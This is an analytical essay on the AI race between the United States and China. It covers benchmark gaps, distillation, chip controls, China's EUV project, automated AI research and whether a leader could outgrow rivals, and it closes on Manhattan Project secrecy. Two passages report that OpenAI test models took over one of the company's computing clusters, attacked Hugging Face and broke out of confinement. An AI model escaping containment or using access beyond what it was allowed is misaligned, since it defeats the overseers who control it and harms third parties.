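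Researchers usually measure the gap by giving many models the same set of tasks, called a benchmark. They find the American model that the best Chinese one now equals and count the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate measurement for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), both government bodies, run their own tests. Stanford University's AI Index uses a ranking based on what users prefer, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind it.

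| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
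| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and American models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Users' preferences between answers | 2.7% |

Three of these rows compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so the comparison is a fair guide to the national gap, though Chinese companies also keep some good models closed. The four-month figure comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch AI had estimated three months the previous October, and a stricter test raises the new estimate to six.

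The gap in months also depends on which American model one picks. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind GPT-5 and five months behind Gemini. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's results and measure the distance between the lines, though this method can hide a sudden change of pace.

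All these methods measure the age of the American model that a rival has just matched. That age equals the time the rival still needs to reach the leader's current level only if the rival advances from there as fast as the leader did. AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

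CAISI treats the models like pupils sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a points scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

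Stanford's 2.7% is much harder to interpret, because it is a percentage difference between scores on a scale with no natural zero. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions are easy for both models, so such a ranking is a poor guide to how they compare on the hardest work.

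Other percentages have the same weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. None of these figures can be converted into months.

### Why the scores can mislead

Developers choose which of their own scores to publish. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro about two months behind the American models. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using a list of tests that it had fixed in advance and that included some non-public ones. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, against 61% for Opus 4.8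 and 80% for Mythos Preview. All of these models scored 95% or more on three school mathematics contests, which were too easy to separate them.

Questions from public benchmarks can also leak into training data, and developers may tune their models to well-known tests. The online analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an error, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

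Public release dates understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months.

Tests of a narrow skill can exaggerate the gap instead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released in July. In one test, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Kimi K3 scored 32%. The American models gained full control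 of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

That is a large difference, but it concerns one kind of attack on one piece of software. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap was smaller between the versions customers could use.

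The rivals' models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker, but a user with a fixed budget could try far more often. A model that trails the leader can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

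The errors that understate the gap seem larger than those that overstate it. ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months is therefore reasonable for the best models each side has built, including unreleased ones, though nobody outside the companies can check it.

### Published research and hiring

Ideas spread easily between countries. A researcher in Beijing can read the same papers and blog posts as one in San Francisco, and training data that American companies buy at a high price often costs less a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

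China also has the people to use these ideas. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and a growing number stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The main handicap for researchers in China is a shortage of chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

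American companies have responded by publishing less. This also keeps ideas from other American researchers, and it doesn't stop engineers from taking the methods with them when they change jobs. The best defence against rivals hiring them may be to remain the most attractive place to work.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is often legitimate, as when companies make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' joint safety body, uses "adversarial distillation" for cases where someone gets the answers covertly, often in breach of the terms of use (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). The copier's gain depends on how many answers it can collect and how much compute it has to train on them.

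OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of this in early 2026 (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had reported more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, and described the conduct as a breach of contract. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, most of them about programming. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges and Xiaomi of collecting customers' coding sessions.

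Chinese laboratories deny the practice, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the published figures, because the accusers hold the records and compete with the companies they accuse. The accusations are more credible because three American companies reported the same thing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

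The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. IFP has made the most careful estimate, which ChinaTalk sets out. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. From past trends, IFP calculated that this alone should put the American laboratories 13 months ahead. It then used the little evidence available, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months is close to the measured gap, but the match is not strong confirmation, since published ideas, stolen secrets or better engineering could account for some of the reduction.

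Laboratories now hide most of the reasoning their models produce before answering, which is the most useful part to copy. They also use software to spot suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these steps have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Programming skills are especially hard to protect from copying because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to reveal each edit, and a rival can run the finished code to check that it works.

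### Stolen model weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would not need distillation, but there is little public evidence of such thefts. Chinese companies' public models still trail the American ones, which suggests that no Chinese company is selling a stolen copy of the latest American system. A government that had stolen one might keep it for its own use, in which case public benchmarks would not reveal the theft.

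There is better evidence that the laboratories are vulnerable. The OpenAI test models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, as IFP notes. An experienced intelligence service is more patient than those models were and can also recruit laboratory staff. IFP recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on standards for protecting model weights and test those standards in a government facility. Stricter security would probably slow research, because scientists need frequent access to the weights.

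### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Anthropic reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites statements by American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Chinese companies can rent restricted American chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Ahmed reported in November that the rules on renting chips abroad had tightened.

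The United States can also license sales of controlled chips to China. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that access to these chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Anthropic fears that licensed sales would let China use American hardware at home and export Chinese hardware.

IFP's estimate allows a rough calculation of what ending the smuggling would achieve, although IFP itself doesn't make it. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same amount, then

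lead from compute = 13 × log(ratio) / log(16)

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power. Without that third, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lead from 13 months to about 15. Two months is a modest gain for a policy that would have to stop nearly every smuggler. The formula also helps explain why China has stayed fairly close with so much less hardware.

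### China's secret chip-making machine

China could eventually escape the controls by making equally good chips itself, but it is far from doing so. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need.

China's largest obstacle is that it has never been able to buy the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype of such a machine. Some people familiar with the work called it China's Manhattan Project. The story relied on unnamed sources, so its details are less certain than those of the historical cases.

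Reuters reported that the prototype came out of a six-year government effort in which Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes. The team included former ASML engineers. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found old colleagues at the site who were also using aliases. Managers kept teams apart so that few employees knew the full scope of the work. Secrecy mattered because the project depended on foreign parts, some taken from older ASML machines, and other governments could cut off the supply if they discovered the project.

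The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled almost a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report. The engineers still lacked mirrors and lenses as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

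ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not reach the market in quantity until 2019. China could plausibly go faster, because it knows the method works and has hired people with practical skills that stolen drawings don't convey. But a machine that makes the right light may still be too slow or too inaccurate for a factory. In May 2026 Anthropic still listed the lack of EUV machines among the main reasons Chinese chipmakers could not compete. The Chinese government's 2028 target is for a first working chip, and mass production would take longer.

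American lawmakers also want to tighten controls on older equipment. The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would restrict rivals' ability to make chips, according to War on the Rocks. Anthropic supports further limits on the previous generation of chip-printing machines and on their repair, because China depends on these machines until it has its own EUV machines.

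### Have export controls lengthened the gap?

The United States began restricting exports of its best AI chips in 2022, and the average gap since 2023 has been seven months. War on the Rocks argues that the American lead in models has weakened despite the controls. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, so a weaker lead wouldn't show that the controls failed. Executives of Chinese AI companies say the controls have caused a shortage of compute that is holding them back.

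Lower spending by Chinese companies explains part of the shortage. Heffernan cites projections by Goldman Sachs that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. If compute were proportional to spending, the American advantage would be about 7.5 to one instead of 16 to one. The formula above then gives a lead of about nine months instead of thirteen, so the controls might account for roughly four months. This estimate is very crude. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls would account for more of the lead.

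Critics argue that the controls speed up China's development of substitutes. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called them a failure in 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors, though his company loses sales because of them. DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips, according to Ahmed. Anthropic replies that China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. That is true of China's general policy, but the EUV project fits the critics' argument better. Reuters dates its start to about 2019, roughly when American pressure stopped ASML from delivering an EUV machine to China.

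Both sides can be right about different years. The controls seem to have slowed China's AI companies by some months in the 2020s, but they have also given the Chinese government a strong reason to build an industry that could make them useless in the 2030s. Whether the controls are worth it depends on how much the next few years matter. Anthropic thinks they matter a great deal, because it expects AI to transform economies and armed forces by 2028.

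In the better of its two scenarios for that year, the United States has stopped the smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the worse one, the United States has not acted, and China is only a few months behind and uses AI more widely in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the policies it recommends would hold back its competitors.

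The lower end of Anthropic's range agrees with other estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not draw on American progress. The upper end, 24 months, looks much harder to reach. By the same formula, the leader would need about 170 times as much compute as China has, unless AI systems began to speed up the leader's research, which Anthropic expects them to do.

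Ahmed reported in November 2026 that the gap might be somewhat wider, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and the action against distillation. It's less clear how large a lead American officials would consider sufficient. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead, and none of them had a clear answer.

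## Could AI that does AI research put a leader out of reach?

A small lead in AI could become a very large one if the leader's models sped up its research and its rivals had nothing similar. The size of the lead would depend on how much the models sped up research, how long the leader was the only one with such models, and whether rivals could steal the results. By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the research work at the leading American companies, but there was mixed evidence on whether this was making AI improve faster.

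### The feedback loop

In automated AI research, AI systems design and train better AI systems. A developer has its best model write code, run experiments and interpret the results. This work produces training methods that yield more capable models with the same chips. The developer uses those methods to train its next model, which is a better researcher than the last, and then repeats the process.

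In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the use of AI to improve AI research the core feedback loop. In a slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a loop in software from loops in chip design and chip production. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could run fastest, and inside a single company. A loop in chip production would favour a state with a lot of industry.

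Whether feedback makes progress keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement speeds up later ones. Suppose a developer's methods become 1% more efficient, so it needs 1% less compute for the same result. If the flow of further improvements then rises by less than 1%, efficiency growth slows down. If it rises by exactly 1%, efficiency keeps growing at a steady percentage rate. If it rises by more than 1%, growth keeps getting faster even without more staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

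Small changes in the pace of progress make a large difference over time. If a model's ability first doubles in four months and the pace stays steady, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10% longer, ten take 64.

### What slows it down

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the response to a 1% improvement has been well below 1% in industries from farming to semiconductors, so firms have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

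AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Many past improvements have also worked best in very large training runs, so a developer that stopped adding chips might keep finding better methods but gain little from them.

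Experiments take time, however quickly the researcher thinks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training a system from scratch takes months. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, research as a whole runs 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would run only five times as fast. At Anthropic, Claude models already write code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company now has Claude review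 the code too. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still have to do much of the checking.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. A leader might therefore get much better at designing training methods while its models improved much more slowly at running a factory or planning a military operation. Its research lead would then give it little usable power for some time.

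### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Much depends on how quickly methods improve when research effort grows. Eth and Davidson concluded from past data that, once AI systems did all the research, the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns even with no additional chips. They accept that long training runs and costly experiments would be obstacles, but think developers could work around both.

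*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by counting researchers. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI research effort matches that of people. But Amdahl's law still limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress.

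Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training methods have each grown about threefold a year. For the loop to sustain itself, a threefold gain in efficiency must therefore produce models good enough to at least triple research effort. A threefold gain is worth about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

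They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort, and the acceleration would fade.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and making an engineer faster does not speed up the experiments. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. Two of the researchers work at METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calculation "very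 loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Fast progress alone would not show that AI is speeding up AI research. AI companies' total stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and that growth would produce rapid improvement even if AI did none of the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that improvements take time to reach the next model, so self-improvement could reach a critical level before anyone could see it in the results.

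### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People can badly misjudge such gains. Cunningham and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

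Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model achieved a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models.

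Choosing what to work on remains the main human advantage. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. Because the sample includes only cases where the researcher chose poorly, the results show that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

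In September Anthropic began a regular series with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work had reached the top level, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

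OpenAI's figures mostly concern how much AI its researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of its research compute used to run models to write code grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A company chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher using almost no AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August, which would come to roughly $150,000 over a working year. Spending that much suggests that OpenAI finds the AI useful, but neither figure measures how much faster the research went.

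IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026, but Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors. IFP also thinks that fully automating AI research might only keep progress going at its present rate. This could happen if improvements were getting harder to find and the growing number of automated researchers only made up for that.

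Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP, which also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by November some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027. In August 2025, professional forecasters were more cautious about a sudden change of pace. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips with better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

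### How a speed-up changes the lag

Even a temporary speed-up could change the distance between two states considerably. Suppose that each doubles the capability of its AI every four months, and that the follower trails by four months. The leader's AI is then twice as capable. For the next year the leader's research runs twice as fast, while the follower's continues at the old pace. The leader completes six doublings and the follower three, so the advantage grows from 2 times to 16 times. The follower would now need 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's present level. In general:

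new lag = old lag + (speed-up − 1) × time

With these numbers, the lag would be 4 + (2 − 1) × 12 = 16 months. A 25% speed-up for a year would add three months. With a fivefold speed-up, the same four-month lag would grow in eleven months to four years, about as long as the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb.

The usual comparison of release dates would miss two-thirds of this change. The leader passed the follower's final level four months into the year, so an analyst would report that the gap had grown from four months to eight, when the true lag had grown to 16 months.

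The formula holds only if the follower never gets the same speed-up. But a follower that improves its own models may eventually use them to speed up its research too. The table shows the position after a year in four cases, with lags measured in months of progress at the original pace.

| What happens during the year | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 2 times | 4 months |
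| Only the leader speeds up | 16 times | 16 months |
| The follower speeds up equally, four months later | 4 times | 8 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, but the follower steals its model after six months | 2.8 times | 6 months |

In the third case the follower works twice as fast, so it would need four months to reach the leader's present level, just as it did at the start. If it keeps following the same path, it will stay four months behind, but the leader can gain more capability in that time as the pace increases. If capability came to double every two weeks, a four-month lead would make the leader about 400 times as capable. If the acceleration soon ran out, the follower would reach the same plateau four months later, and the leader's advantage would largely disappear. Today's gap of several months could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving when the leader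 tries to use it.

### What a theft would leave unequal

A single theft removes the whole gap in models. In the table's last case, the follower's lag had grown to ten months by the middle of the year. The follower then caught up by stealing the leader's model, but by the end of the year it was six months behind again because the leader was still working twice as fast.

A stolen model would normally speed up the thief's research as well. The thief would still have fewer chips. The previous section cited an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. With a sixteenth of Anthropic's compute, a thief could run fewer than 2,000 of the same agents where Anthropic runs 30,000, and it would have fewer chips for their experiments. After the theft, the lag grows at a rate that depends on the difference in speed:

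lag = (leader's speed-up − thief's speed-up) × time since the theft

If the thief's research ran 1.5 times as fast as before and the leader's ran twice as fast, the thief would fall six months behind over the following year. It could avoid this by stealing again if it kept its access, so the leader has to protect every new model.

Theft might also become harder. One commenter in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know any secrets to sell, and the leader's better AI will defend its computers. The commenter also thinks it would be easy to stop the AI systems themselves from leaking, but that looks optimistic for now, because OpenAI's test agents broke out of their confinement in July 2026.

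### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A state that led in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI and robots could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. The essay uses this formula, in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace:

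Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and k is set so that they grow by 6% and 4% a year at first. The larger bloc then has 69% of the total after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. No economy could follow this curve for much longer, because the formula soon gives infinite output, but the leader's share would already be overwhelming.

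The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work. Otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves, form a larger economy and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought suggests that AI could raise its share to about 70% if the US economy grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain's did in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A bloc that cut off the rest of the world would suffer at first, since no country makes everything it needs, and chipmaking alone depends on firms in many countries. Forethought thinks a leader might accept this, because an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

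Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German workers might use an American model to learn how to build better robots in a German factory, and the robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but a ban would make the whole world poorer, including the United States, and might lose the business to China. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips.

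A country that reached, say, 90% of world output might still lose its lead once technology stopped advancing and other countries caught up. Forethought suggests that it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

It also considers whether a single company could do it. A company with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But the essay estimates that such equipment would at first take about a year to double. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, during which its rivals could copy its technology and its government could step in.

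## What goes wrong when a government funds and runs the programme?

A government that runs a secret weapons programme decides who may know about it, how long it goes on and whether it is safe. People who might correct a mistake, such as legislators, doctors or outside scientists, often find out years later. The Manhattan Project built its bomb despite this secrecy. Companies hide mistakes too, but a government can also classify the evidence and prosecute whoever releases it.

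### Money that Congress could not question

Legislators control a programme mainly through its budget, so they need to know what they are paying for. According to Ord, the Manhattan Project at its peak employed one in a thousand Americans and used about 0.05% of the country's output. The War Department hid the money in the military budget under vague headings such as "expediting production", and almost everyone in Congress voted for it without knowing what it was for.

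By February 1944 the department needed more money than it could easily hide. Stimson, Bush and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told three leaders of the House about the bomb that month, and four senators in June. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, agreed to get the money through without a debate. In May 1945, after Representative Albert Engel objected to voting for such sums blindly, the army showed him and four other House members round the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

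Harry Truman came across the project by accident while leading a Senate committee that looked for waste in war spending. In June 1943 he asked about a huge site in Washington State where the army was building plutonium reactors. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman called off the inquiry. He still knew very little when Roosevelt's death made him president on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the project briefly that evening, and on 25 April he and Groves explained it in detail. The order to use the bomb went out on 25 July, three months after that meeting.

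Officials worried that they would face scrutiny once the war ended. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project had cost almost $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. He suggested a review by outside scientists. This fear may also have given officials a reason to finish and use the bomb, since a weapon that helped end the war would justify the expense. Historians disagree about how much it influenced them.

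### Work that continued after the German threat ended

A large programme creates jobs and factories that depend on it, and its managers can usually find a new reason to continue if the old one disappears. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

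Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that security officers had accused him of planning to join the Soviets, and that he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. This secrecy kept his departure from starting a discussion. He thought most of the others stayed out of scientific curiosity, to save American lives in the war with Japan, or because they feared for their careers.

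Germany had never been the government's only reason for building the bomb. Officials discussed using the first one against the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan. When Germany surrendered, the war with Japan continued and the work sped up, but nobody asked the scientists whether they accepted the new purpose. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder than after the German surrender.

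### Harm that secrecy hid

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste dried out and heated up until it blew off the concrete lid. The wind carried radioactive material about 300 kilometres. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area, many without an explanation.

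The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had collected reports of the accident by the early 1960s but released none until 1977. Its reasons are uncertain, though critics suspected it wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity.

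In the United States, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it so they could set safe limits for workers who handled it. They told almost none of the patients what they were doing. In April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He was protecting the agency's reputation, since the results would hardly have helped anyone build a bomb.

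In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients who had been injected with plutonium, and President Clinton then appointed a committee to investigate. The committee reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably did no physical harm. The committee condemned the plutonium injections more strongly, but nearly all of those patients had died by then.

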